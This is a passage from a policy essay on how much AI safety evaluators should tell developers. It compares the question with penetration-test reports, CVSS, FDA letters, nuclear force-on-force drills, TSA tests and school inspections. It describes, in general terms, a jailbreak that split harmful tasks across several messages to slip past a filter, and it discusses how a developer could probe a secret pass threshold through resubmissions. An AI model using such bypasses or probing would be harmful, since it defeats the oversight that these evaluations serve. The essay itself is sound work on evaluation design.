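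The outside experts are the most interesting part of this procedure for AI testing. An expert could confirm that a grader had marked a harmless reply as harmful, without the company's engineers seeing the other requests. The Commission wrote the rule to protect the secrets of people who supply documents, so it would need some adaptation to protect tests.

All these rights apply only in proceedings that may end in a fine, so they don't oblige the AI Office to send a company the results of an ordinary evaluation. In urgent cases, the Commission may also order a company to keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, if the evidence at first sight shows a breach of the law and a risk of serious damage. The 21 days for a reply don't apply at that stage, so a company in Europe could also lose a product quickly. But the Commission would have to point to an apparent breach of a published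 law, and Anthropic received no such explanation on 12 June.

### Whether a developer should get reasons

The fairness argument for giving reasons is that developers can't correct an evaluator's mistakes if they can't see them. Suppose the model in the invented test answers 27 requests, two more than the limit, and the evaluator reports only "fail". Three of those answers were vague replies that a grader wrongly counted as harmful, so the true total is 24 and the model should have passed. The developer would easily win an appeal if it could read the three replies, but without them it has no grounds for one. It also couldn't tell if the evaluator had tested an old version of the model or accidentally switched off a filter.

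Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, makes this argument about the NSA's role and contrasts that role with drug approval and vehicle safety, where governments publish criteria and keep records that courts or independent experts can eventually review. Some members of Congress made a related complaint to Kessler. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to single companies, when it should write rules that apply to everyone.

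The main argument against giving developers reasons for a verdict is that the reasons can reveal how the test works. Hickok accepts that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. A developer that knows exactly where the threshold lies can also adjust a model to score just below it on the benchmark while leaving the model about as dangerous.

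Giving only pass/fail verdicts doesn't keep a threshold secret for long if a developer can keep resubmitting. Suppose a developer knows only that the limit on harmful answers is somewhere between 0 and 16%, and can measure its own model's rate fairly well. It submits a version at 8%, which fails, and then one at 4%, which passes. A version at 6% fails and one at 5% passes. After four verdicts, the developer knows that the limit is between 5% and 6%. Chance errors would slow this down, and a company can't easily measure its score on a classified benchmark. Still, an evaluator that gives many verdicts will gradually reveal its threshold, so the need for secrecy is a better reason to limit the number of tries than to withhold every explanation.

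Evaluators can give many useful reasons for a verdict by describing the evidence, without revealing the threshold at which the government decides to act. The developer in the invented case needs three replies and the grader's marks, and Anthropic needed a description of the jailbreak.

A developer will appeal a failure it thinks is wrong, but it won't report a pass it doesn't deserve, much as Barr expects banks to complain only about the parts of the stress test that are too strict. If an appeal just reruns the test, it also gives the developer an extra try, which would raise the 6% model's chance of passing from 20% to 36%. An appeal should therefore examine a specific error the developer alleges, and someone should check a sample of passes with equal care.

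The Federation of American Scientists proposes assessors that could do this. The US government already funds research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that can handle classified work and don't depend on AI companies for money. Under the proposal, these centres would assess models against the classified standard, and government agencies would still make the final decision. Such a centre could find that the NSA had misapplied its threshold and still keep the threshold secret from the developer. Using one would add time and cost to a review that may last only 30 days.

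It would also help if both sides agreed in advance on what makes a finding serious. Anthropic noted after the suspension that governments have no accepted standard for when to act on a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has begun drafting one that rates a jailbreak on four questions:

- How much more can an attacker do than with tools that are already available?
- For how many different kinds of attack does the method work?
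- How much skill and effort does it take to turn the method into an attack?
- How easily could someone find the method?

A government that used such a scale could report four ratings with its verdict without disclosing its tests. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic's evidence that other models could do the same things bears mainly on the first rating. Officials might have disagreed, but they would at least have been arguing about a stated criterion. One objection is that companies wrote the draft and will want it to rate most jailbreaks as minor. A government should therefore set the cut-off itself.

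Kessler told the committee that more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more national security. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, as long as the law required disclosure and allowed the company to go to court. Under such a law, officials could still stop a dangerous release with a one-line order, but they would have to give the developer their findings while the restriction was in force, so the developer could use them to fix the model or show that the order was a mistake.

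## How penetration testers report what they find

Penetration testers also have to decide how much detail to report, and they usually tell the system's owner almost everything. A company hires them to attack its computers as a criminal would, and they report how they got in and what the company should repair. AISI and CAISI borrow a good deal from this practice when they report vulnerabilities to AI companies.

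### What goes into a report

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, written for NIST by Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008), divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. In the planning phase, the testers and the system's owner agree which systems may be attacked, when, and with what methods. In discovery, the testers gather information and look for possible flaws. In the attack phase, they exploit a flaw to confirm that it is real, and often use the access they gain to find others.

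Penetration testers report throughout a test. They keep a log, and if they gain control of a critical system, they tell the owner immediately, as CAISI did once it had a working attack on ChatGPT Agent.

The *Reporting* chapter of the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) divides the final document into two parts. Managers get an executive summary with the aims of the test, an overall risk rating, statistics and a prioritised repair plan. Engineers get a technical report covering the scope, the path of each attack, its effects and the remedies.

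The table shows the usual parts of a finding for one weakness from the invented AI test, the filter's failure to catch harmful tasks split over several messages.

| Part of the report | What the evaluator might write |
| --- | --- |
| Scope | We tested the release version with all filters on. We had five days and did not test images. |
| Severity | Medium. The method works in several fields but takes some skill. |
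| Evidence | The model gave six harmful replies, which we attach. |
| Steps to reproduce | Send these four messages in this order, with these settings. The attack works about half the time. |
| Root cause | The filter appears to score each message separately. |
| Suggested remedy | Score the whole conversation, and check the effect on long harmless ones. |
| Retest | We will try new tasks, split in other ways. |

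Pulse Security's *After the Report is Delivered* (2026), by a tester at a New Zealand company, treats reproducing the flaw as the critical step, because staff who can't see it for themselves tend to apply fixes blindly. The tester dislikes screenshots from specialist software as evidence, since the engineer fixing the flaw may not own or understand that software. An AI evaluator could cause the same problem by sending developers an example that runs only in the evaluator's own test software.

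Suggested remedies can be too vague to help. Galanska, Kruzikova and colleagues (2025) studied how usable penetration test reports are, and advise testers to avoid generic recommendations. They would prefer that testers offer several options, assess what each would affect, and say which one they favor.

Penetration testing guides also ask testers to include positive findings. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) asks for a list of the targets that testers failed to break into and a measure of how many attacks the defences stopped. This helps the owner avoid weakening a defence that works. Failed attacks are among the details an AI evaluator has more reason to withhold, because an attack that failed this year might succeed on next year's model if the developer hasn't seen it.

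PTES separates systemic problems from symptoms. A computer that lacks one security update is a symptom, and the systemic problem may be that nobody at the company is responsible for installing updates. PTES says in a note on root causes that "Root Cause is never a patch". Scarfone and colleagues give similar examples, including poor training and security software that doesn't fit the rest of the system.

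### Scoring severity

A test may produce dozens of findings, so the system's owner has to decide which to fix first. HIPAA Journal reports data from Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, in which 13.3% of the flaws found in healthcare organisations were serious. At that rate, a hospital that fixes serious flaws first would start with about one finding in eight.

The usual scale for severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In its current versions, a score of 0.1 to 3.9 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and 9.0 or more is critical.

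Pulse Security's article contains a sample finding that shows how the scoring works. A patient logs in to a health website, changes the patient number in a request from 12345 to 12346, and receives a stranger's diagnosis. In version 3.1 of CVSS, for a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable system, the basic score is the sum of two numbers, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10:

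impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

exploitability = 8.22 × V × K × P × U

C, I and A stand for the damage to confidentiality, data integrity and system availability. Here the attacker can read records but can't alter them or shut anything down, so C takes its highest value, 0.56, the other two are zero, and the impact is 3.60.

The other four letters describe how easy the attack is. It works over the internet (V = 0.85) and needs no special conditions (K = 0.77). The attacker needs an ordinary account (P = 0.62), but no victim has to click on anything (U = 0.85). These values give a subscore of 2.84 for ease of attack, and the total score is 6.5, which is medium.

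Pulse Security's sample rates the flaw as high. The formula doesn't factor in that the records are medical, but a tester who knows the client can. If the attacker didn't need an account, the score would rise to 7.5.

The National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a US government page, warns that CVSS does not measure risk. The database publishes only the basic score, which leaves out whether attackers are already using a flaw and how much damage it would do to a particular organisation. CVSS has optional parts for both.

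If a software maker announces a flaw but gives no details, the database's staff have a rule to assume the worst and score it 10.0. A developer that receives only "fail" from a government evaluator is in much the same position as those staff, and assuming the worst would be expensive if the problem were minor.

#### A scale for jailbreaks

AI has no agreed equivalent. The closest is the draft scale that Anthropic has been developing with other companies since the Fable 5 suspension, but it covers only hacking. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

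The rater scores the jailbreak on the draft's four questions, which cover added ability, breadth, effort and ease of discovery, and adds the scores to get a provisional level. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, the rater records CJS-0 and stops. Otherwise the rater may raise the provisional level but never lower it. One reason to raise it is that the developer has no quick fix, a factor the basic CVSS score does not include.

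A jailbreak's severity rating depends on when it is assigned. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would get CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. Evaluators should therefore date the ratings in their reports and name the tools they compared the model with.

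Secrecy affects the two scales in opposite ways. The National Vulnerability Database gives the top score to a flaw that hasn't been described. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero for ease of discovery, which can lower its overall level. That is reasonable as long as the method doesn't leak and nobody else finds it. But a developer could take the lower level to mean that a fix can wait, so a government evaluator should report the four scores separately.

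The draft doesn't rate biology jailbreaks, such as the one in the invented test, or findings from capability and alignment tests. Evaluators who want to rank them have to explain their reasoning in words.

### Different documents for different readers

A full penetration-test report would be very useful to a criminal. Scarfone and colleagues call such data "a blueprint and roadmap" for an attack. They recommend encrypting it and limiting who can read it. Some clients don't let outside testers keep access to the data after they deliver the report.

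Scarfone and colleagues also expect one test to need several reports, each for a different audience. The payment-card industry does this routinely with its security assessments. An assessor writes a long Report on Compliance that records what they checked and found under each of the industry standard's 12 main requirements. The assessor and the company also sign a much shorter Attestation of Compliance, which gives the scope, date and overall result. A shop choosing a payment processor can ask for the attestation without learning how the processor arranges its network.

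The standard also requires a penetration test at least once a year and a repeat test after the company corrects the weaknesses that testers exploited. So the short document depends on detailed work that most of its readers never see.

Some testing companies provide a letter for the same purpose. Intigriti's *Hybrid letter of attestation example* describes how the company tests and notes that the researcher worked within a scope the customer had defined. A reader should look for the statement about scope first, because a customer could exclude its weakest system and still get an accurate letter.

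Public bodies can also combine results from several tests in one report. Between 2020 and 2022, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) ran penetration tests on ten states' systems for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Its *Summary Report of Prior Office of Inspector General Penetration Tests* (2025) covers all ten and came out about three years after the last test. Combining the results and delaying publication make such a summary less useful to an attacker, but also to a patient who wants to know about one state.

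#### How European banks learn about an attack

European financial authorities have a more elaborate arrangement. In 2018 the European Central Bank and national central banks created TIBER-EU, a common framework for testing financial firms with realistic attacks. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) now requires firms that the authorities select to go through a test of this kind at least every three years. Technical standards that took effect in July 2025 set out the procedure, which for a bank goes roughly like this:

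1. A small control team inside the bank prepares the test with the authority. The bank's defenders don't know about it.
2. Outside specialists study who might attack the bank and how. A team of attackers then spends at least 12 weeks attacking its live systems. If they get stuck, the control team may help them past an obstacle.
3. When the attack is over, the control team tells the defenders. The attackers have four weeks to write their report, and the defenders receive it.
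4. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the defenders write their own report, and the two sides replay the attack together.
5. The bank gives the authority a summary of the findings and a remediation plan, with root causes, priorities and the people responsible.
6. The authority issues an attestation that the bank carried out the test as the rules require.

The attestation confirms that the test was done properly, not that the bank is secure. A bank whose testers reached the payment system can receive the same attestation as one that kept them out. Its main use is to let authorities in other EU countries accept the test instead of ordering another. Because a bank can't fail by having weaknesses, it has less reason to hide or dispute them.

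The replay probably teaches the defenders more than the written report alone. The attackers know what they did and when, and the defenders know which alarms went off and how they interpreted them. An AI evaluator and a developer could do the same with a jailbreak by comparing each message with the score the developer's filter gave it.

Secrecy and detail don't conflict in these tests because the defenders can't prepare for the attack beforehand but learn nearly everything about it afterwards. The next test may be three years away, and by then the attackers will have a new scenario. An AI evaluator, however, may have to retest the same kind of weakness within weeks.

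### When a detailed report leads to a narrow patch

The best-known evidence that software makers' patches can be incomplete comes from Google, whose staff track zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available. Stone (2022), of the company's Project Zero team, counted 18 zero-days in the first half of 2022 and found that at least nine were variants of flaws that software makers had already patched. Google (2023) counted 41 zero-days for the whole year, of which 17 (41%) were variants, compared with 25% in 2020. Eight of the 17 were variants of zero-days that attackers had used in the previous two years.

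The repairs in Stone's examples failed in different ways. For one flaw in Windows and another in Chromium, the code behind the Chrome browser, the developers blocked the route that the example attack took but left the underlying fault. Attackers then reached it by another route. On the iPhone, Apple's fix checked whether a size was too large but not whether it was too small. The developers of Safari's browser engine fixed a flaw in 2013 and accidentally undid the fix in 2016, and attackers used the flaw in 2022.

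Google calls a patch correct if it completely stops exploitation of the reported bug, and comprehensive if it also covers every other place that needs the fix. A filter that blocked only the exact passage of text used in the invented jailbreak would be neither, because a reworded passage might still get through.

The 41% is a share of the flaws that attackers used, so we can infer little from it about how often patches fail. If software makers had repaired 3,000 flaws and attackers had got round 17 of the repairs, the failure rate would be under 1%. Google also can't tell how much of the rise since 2020 happened because its researchers got better at recognising variants. Some of the cases, such as the Safari one, weren't caused by a narrow repair.

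The figures also do not show that detailed reports cause narrow patches. A maker that blocks only the demonstrated route has used the example without addressing why it worked. Without the example, it might have repaired nothing. Google itself recommends sharing more technical detail, including samples of the attacks. Stone would also like makers to show a planned fix to the person who reported the flaw, who can check whether it is complete. AI evaluators could review planned fixes in the same way, with little effort, before anyone spends time on a formal retest.

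Newer figures on variants are hard to find. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 zero-days in 2025 but doesn't give the share that were variants. Individual cases still occur. In May 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within organisations. Microsoft patched the flaws on 8 July, but ten days later attackers were using new versions that got round the patches by exploiting the same logic through other paths, according to Netlas' *When Patches Fail* (2025).

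#### One flaw or a pattern

When a system's owner treats each finding separately, similar bugs can remain elsewhere. This happened at Manage My Health, a New Zealand service that holds medical records. According to a review cited by Pulse Security, penetration tests before the service was breached had regularly found the same type of bug in different places. The intruder used another instance of it. The New Zealand Ministry of Health says the breach affected more than 99,000 people. It attributes the breach to several weaknesses, so a better response to the test reports might not have been enough to prevent it.

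A tester with limited time can rarely tell whether a bug is a one-off or part of a pattern, so the system's owner has to search for other instances. In Pulse Security's sample finding about patient records, the tester reported one faulty part of the website, and the developers found the same missing check in eight parts. They fixed all eight and added an automatic rule that flags the mistake in new code. Such a search isn't always worth the effort, because fixing a whole pattern can take weeks or months, while fixing a single mistake may take an afternoon.

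#### Repairs that arrive late or not at all

Some fixes take a long time to reach users. A researcher reported a flaw in a graphics chip to Google's Android team in July 2022. The team marked it "Won't Fix" because it affected only certain devices, and passed it to the chip's designer, ARM. ARM released a fix in October. In November Google found attackers using the flaw, but Android didn't include the fix until April 2023. Beer (2022), of Project Zero, found that fixes for flaws in the same family of chips had not reached phones from Google, Samsung, Xiaomi and others.

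Delays in patching may be getting worse. Tenable, drawing on Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, reports that organisations are taking longer to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and that the number needing urgent attention is growing fast. Tenable sells software for managing such flaws, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious.

Owners don't always let the testers check the repair. Some of Pulse Security's clients now check repairs themselves, using the original report as a guide. Scarfone and colleagues mention a still cheaper option, having the responsible staff sign a document that lists what they have done, but warn that it is risky.

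They also advise that a retest should be a "mirror copy" of the first test. That is sensible for checking that someone has installed an update, but it would have passed the Windows and Chromium patches because the demonstrated attacks no longer worked. Pulse Security suggests also changing the test cases, which is closer to what an AI evaluator needs.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A penetration tester's client pays for the test and normally wants to learn about its weaknesses before criminals find them. The tester has no reason to withhold a flaw, whereas some government agencies withhold flaws for their own use. An AI developer also benefits from learning about a jailbreak before attackers do, but the test may delay its product.

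Penetration testers' clients are more like AI developers than they seem, because people inside a client company have different interests. Scarfone and colleagues describe staff who fear a reprimand, and administrators who tighten their settings for the test and restore the old ones afterwards. The researchers recommend occasional tests without warning. In the payment-card industry, a company can also lose business over a bad result, so it has much the same temptation as an AI developer to prepare for the assessment.

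Most attack methods in ordinary security are public. The NIST guide describes a free toolkit of more than 300 testing tools, and PTES recommends that testers report every step they took. A client that knows the methods and the steps can usually stop the next attack only by securing its systems, which is the purpose of the test. An AI developer often has the easier option of blocking the exact wording of the testers' prompts.

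Penetration testers can also be open because most of them aren't trying to measure anything. They look for flaws, and if the client repairs everything in the report, the next tester looks for others. A government evaluator often has to say whether one model is safer than another, or safe enough to release. For that it needs a test that gives comparable results over time, and every item it hands over makes that harder. If the evaluator doesn't plan to use a weakness again in a measurement, it can be about as open with the developer about that weakness as a penetration tester would be.

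The largest difference is in the repair. The developers of the patient records website could list and check every part of it that accepted a patient number, and afterwards patients could still open their own records but nobody else's. Developers can't check a model this way, because nobody can list every way of phrasing a harmful request.

An AI filter also has to distinguish between harmful and harmless requests that look alike. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" in which the filter blocks requests that are probably harmless but close to the hacking requests the company wants Fable 5 to refuse. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin catches more attacks and annoys more honest users, but the model can still help an attacker who gets past the filter.

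Ordinary software also has weaknesses that the client can't fix. Pulse Security gives the example of Microsoft's system for signing in once to many services. An attacker who takes over an employee's computer can copy the digital token that proves the employee has signed in, and Microsoft offers no setting that prevents this without breaking the service. The client can only watch for suspicious use, plan for a break-in, record the decision to accept the remaining risk and set a date to review it. A report on a jailbreak will probably need to end with similar steps more often than it can list the problem as fixed.

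Unlike a phone maker, an AI company that runs a model on its own servers can change the filter for every customer at once, without waiting for anyone to install an update. But a developer cannot change copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, so a detailed report mostly helps with the next model.

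## What inspectors tell those they inspect

A company chooses and pays its penetration tester, whereas government inspectors usually come because a law allows them to. Inspectors answer to the public as well as to the people they inspect, so they have to decide what to tell everyone else, as AI evaluators do. Inspectors of drug factories, nuclear plants, airports and schools have made that decision in different ways.

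| Who is inspected | What they receive | When | What the public sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US drug factories | A written list of faults | On the last day of the visit | Some lists, with more planned |
| Companies whose new drug the regulator won't approve | A letter giving the reasons | With the decision | Edited letters, on and off since 2025 |
| US nuclear plants | The plan of a mock attack, then an assessment of the defence | Before and after the exercise | Totals and a rough rating |
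| US airport checkpoints | A restricted account of each weakness | After the test | Occasional summaries |
| English state schools | A report with grades | Within weeks | The same report |

### Drug factories

Before leaving a drug factory, inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must by law give its managers a written list of any objectionable conditions, on a document called Form 483. The FDA says they also read out each observation and discuss it with senior managers, so the company can ask questions while the inspectors are still there.

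FDA's *Inspectional Observations and Citations* describes how inspectors report what they find. They put the riskiest observations first and begin each one with the legal requirement, followed by the specific conditions they saw. An AI evaluator could report the split-message weakness from the invented test the same way. It might have no law to cite, but it could quote the developer's own policy on harmful requests and then describe the six conversations in which the model broke it.

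Inspectors can report this quickly because Form 483 isn't the FDA's final decision. The agency later considers the form together with a longer inspection report, the evidence from the site and the company's reply. The form is also incomplete, because inspectors leave out anything whose significance is still unclear. The company has to correct related faults even if inspectors didn't list them.

In draft guidance on replying to inspection findings, the FDA (2026) says that a company doesn't have to reply in writing but must still correct the faults. The FDA plans to review any reply it receives within 15 business days before deciding what to do next, but it won't ordinarily delay a warning letter to review a later one.

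The FDA recommends that the reply identify the root cause, set dates for the repairs and explain how the company will check that they worked. A senior executive with control over resources should sign it. In one example in the guidance, an inspector sees that staff have cleaned a machine improperly, and interviews reveal that they use the same poor procedure on other machines. The company should investigate all of those machines and every drug it made on them. It should justify leaving any part of its operations out of the investigation.

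The company may also want to ask why its own quality staff didn't find the problem first. An AI developer could learn a lot by asking the same question when an evaluator finds a jailbreak in six hours that the developer's own testers had missed.

A company that disagrees with an observation can contest it in the same reply and include its data. The FDA may check the repairs at the next inspection, and can still take enforcement action if the company has only promised or partly completed them.

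### Reasons for rejecting a drug

When the FDA can't approve a new drug in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why. These letters often suggest how the company could improve its chances of approval. The FDA long treated them as confidential, so companies decided what investors and patients would learn.

*Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie et al., 2015) checked 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 against the companies' press releases. It divided the letters into 687 statements and found a match in the press releases for only 93 (14%). In 24 of the 61 cases, the public learned none of the FDA's reasons from a press release, because the company either issued no release (11 cases) or issued one that matched nothing in the letter (13 cases).

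Companies left some serious findings out of their press releases. Seven letters reported higher death rates among people who took the drug, but only one of the press releases mentioned this. Of the 32 letters that called for a new trial of safety or effectiveness, 19 had a press release that said so.

*Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found even less disclosure at an earlier stage, when the FDA declines to review an application. Companies disclosed only 16 of 103 such refusals, and only 5% of the reasons.

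Similarly, the public learns much of what it knows about AISI's findings from system cards that the developers write. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 included unflattering findings, so the parallel may be too harsh. But Lurie and colleagues could measure what companies had omitted only because they had the confidential letters, and nobody outside AISI and the developers can check system cards against AISI's findings in the same way.

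The FDA can give a company detailed reasons for a rejection without spoiling the next test. If the FDA requests a new trial in its letter, the company has to give the drug to new patients, who serve the same purpose as held-out items, and a drug can't learn to recognise a trial. Detailed reasons don't guarantee approval. Fierce Biotech (2026) reports that in July 2026 Hengrui Pharma and Elevar Therapeutics received a third rejection for the same combination of cancer drugs.

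#### Publishing the letters

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of the letters. Two months later, it released 89 more and promised to publish new ones promptly, naming the company but leaving out trade secrets and personal information. The FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) justifies this with the 2015 study, in which companies failed to mention 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness.

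The policy has been unstable. In April 2026 an unnamed drug company petitioned against it, and the FDA stopped publishing the letters. The petition called the policy unlawful and asked the FDA to notify companies before publication and give them 10 days to object (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). The FDA posted 14 more letters in July, a few days after confirming the pause. In November it appeared to have paused publication again (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

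Removing confidential details is a practical obstacle to publication. Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, considered publishing the letters but decided against it. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* quotes him later explaining that the problem was the staff needed to redact them, not objections from industry. An AI evaluator could avoid much of this work by writing a short public version at the same time as the report for the developer.

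Publishing the FDA's rejection letters seems to have made companies more forthcoming. BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* reports analysts' view that companies now give more detail about rejections, though one of the analysts, Ritu Baral, had seen no formal measurement of this. Baral recalled that when the letters were still private, one company kept telling investors it needed more clarity about what the FDA wanted, even though the rejection letter and the minutes of its meetings with the FDA were perfectly clear.

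The FDA's letters may also change. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, expects both companies and the FDA to write differently now that outsiders will read the results. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, has argued that publication breaks the FDA's own rules, and RAPS's *Expert* reports a concern that it may hinder discussion with companies. If AISI had to publish everything it told a developer, its staff might leave out tentative ideas about a root cause, though these can be among the most useful parts of a report.

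The FDA can also discourage misleading statements without publishing anything. Since August 2026 it has had an agreement to share nonpublic information with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors. *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development* (Studna, 2026) reports that the commission can use the information when it reviews company filings or brings a case. The FDA also plans to publish edited copies of Form 483 and of its inspection reports where appropriate.

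### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests the guards at nuclear plants with mock attacks, which it calls force-on-force exercises. The attackers try to reach a "target set", a minimum group of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or to spent fuel.

A background paper by the NRC describes how an inspection runs:

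1. Inspectors spend a week at the plant. They tour the site, study its written defence plan and work through possible attacks on paper.
2. They give their scenarios to the mock attackers, who turn them into detailed plans. The plant's operator receives the plans so that it can organise the exercise.
3. For two weeks, the attackers rehearse. The operator can object that part of a scenario is unrealistic, lacks detail, or goes beyond the level of attack that the plant must be able to defeat.
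4. The two sides carry out the exercise. The operator reviews its own performance, and the inspectors check that it has recorded every deficiency in its system for correcting problems.

The exercise is informative only if the staff who see the plans keep them from the guards, as in the TIBER-EU tests of banks.

The NRC's "design basis threat" limits the attack by setting out the attackers' characteristics, equipment and tactics in advance, so the two sides have less to argue about afterwards. An AI evaluator and a developer could usefully do the same, agreeing, for example, that a safeguard test represents one skilled person with a week and no inside information. It would then be harder for the developer to dismiss a jailbreak as unrealistic, and the evaluator would not have to reveal any jailbreaks beforehand.

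The public learns much less than the operator. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* says 30 of the 33 exercises in 2025 were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. In an ineffective exercise, the attackers "destroy" or compromise the whole target set. Congress receives the details separately. For security findings at an individual plant, the NRC publishes only whether the most serious one was above the lowest of four levels, because more detail could help a real attacker.

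NucNet reports that after an exercise, an operator might add fences or door locks to slow attackers. The NRC says that the exercises have revealed fewer weaknesses over the past two decades, but that inspectors still find some at plants they have tested several times. These weaknesses often aren't visible in the plant's written plans. The published totals are too small to show a trend. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents* reports that guards failed in one of 23 exercises in 2014. They failed in two of 33 in 2025.

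#### Operators will run the exercises

On 3 April 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted to phase out NRC-led exercises by 2028, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, had asked for this in 2025. Operators will then lead the exercises while the NRC observes. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* says the wider overhaul will cut resources for security inspections by about half.

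The NRC's background paper lists three protections against conflicts of interest in the exercises it leads: independent attackers, standard equipment, and scenarios that the NRC writes with little help from the operator. The NRC already observes some exercises that operators run, which have none of these protections. An operator that designs the attack may, even unintentionally, avoid the kind of attack it is least able to stop.

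The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) criticises a broader set of proposed security rules, which it says would mainly save plant owners money. It is too early to know whether operator-led exercises will find fewer weaknesses. If the reported failure rate drops after 2028, the figures alone won't show whether the guards improved or the attacks became easier. The same problem would arise if AI developers designed their own safeguard tests and governments only watched.

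### Airport checkpoints

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs most airport checkpoints and also tests them in secret. Its testers pose as passengers and try to carry mock bombs or weapons past the screeners. In 2015 news organisations reported that screeners had failed 95% of checkpoint tests by investigators from TSA's parent department.

That year TSA set up a formal process for fixing weaknesses that affected the whole system. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, examined the process in *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests and Address Vulnerabilities* (2019). TSA's testers had submitted nine weaknesses since 2015, and by September 2018 the agency had not formally resolved any of them. In some cases, officials took up to seven months to decide which office should start the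 repair.

TSA's testers worked for the agency that ran the checkpoints, so they didn't have to persuade an outside company to act. They could also share details that GAO had to leave out of its public report. GAO attributed the delays partly to a lack of deadlines and milestones. It recommended that TSA set some, and the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, agreed.

Some of these repairs were probably hard. A weakness in a scanner might require new equipment at hundreds of airports, and people may have worked on problems that were still "not formally resolved." But technical difficulty doesn't explain why it took seven months to choose an office. An AI developer could have the same trouble assigning responsibility for a jailbreak that gets past both the model's training and a separate filter, because each team may expect the other to fix it.

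### English schools

Ofsted, England's school inspectorate, publishes its inspection reports. Until September 2024 it also gave every state school it fully inspected one of four overall grades: outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. A council-run school graded inadequate generally had to become an academy, which meant a change of management.

The government dropped the overall grade because it gave parents little information and put schools under great pressure. Calls for the change had grown after Ruth Perry, the head teacher of Caversham Primary School in Reading, died by suicide in January 2023. Inspectors had rated the school good in every area except leadership, which they judged inadequate because of failings in how the school kept children safe. That one judgement lowered the school's overall grade from outstanding to inadequate. A coroner found that the inspection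 had contributed to Perry's death.

Inspectors returned in the summer of 2023 and graded the school good. The school could evidently correct its failings within months, but a parent who saw only the word "inadequate" would not have known that.

In November 2025 Ofsted introduced report cards. Inspectors now grade areas such as inclusion, achievement, and attendance and behaviour separately, on a five-point scale from "urgent improvement" to "exceptional". They also record whether the school meets the standard for keeping children safe. Parents get more detail, and one poor result no longer determines a single overall grade.

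Teaching unions objected that schools would face several high-stakes grades instead of one. An independent review that Ofsted commissioned from Sinéad Mc Brearty, head of the charity Education Support, concluded that the new system did not reduce the pressure on school leaders to get a good result.

More grades also create more chances for error, as China's several limits for AI services do. If each grade has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a school that receives six grades has about a 47% chance of getting at least one wrong grade.

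#### Did failing an inspection help?

*How should we treat under-performing schools?* (Allen and Burgess, 2012) compared English secondary schools that had only just failed an inspection with schools that had only just passed. Inspectors had judged each school on many separate points as well as overall, so the researchers could estimate how close it had come to the line between passing and failing. This method, called regression discontinuity, relies on schools just above and just below the line being very similar. If their results later diverge, failing the inspection is the most likely cause.

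Test scores at schools that had narrowly failed an inspection rose over the next two to three years, compared with scores at schools that had narrowly passed. The gain was about 10% of a standard deviation, enough to move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile nationally to about the 54th. Scores also rose in compulsory core subjects, so moving pupils to easier courses can't explain the whole gain. Lower-ability pupils benefited little.

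The schools that just passed also received written reports, presumably about rather similar weaknesses. The extra improvement therefore came from the fail and what followed it, such as further visits and the threat of new management. This suggests that people act on detailed findings more readily when ignoring them has consequences. The study can't show whether a fail without detailed findings would have worked as well, because Ofsted gave both groups its findings.

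Hussain (2015), in *Subjective Performance Evaluation in the Public Sector*, found that primary schools also improved their test scores after failing an inspection. The study compared schools that failed early in the school year, before pupils took their tests, with schools that failed after the tests. Hussain found no evidence that the gains came from gaming the tests, and suggested that inspectors who watch lessons may make gaming harder.

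### Announced and unannounced visits

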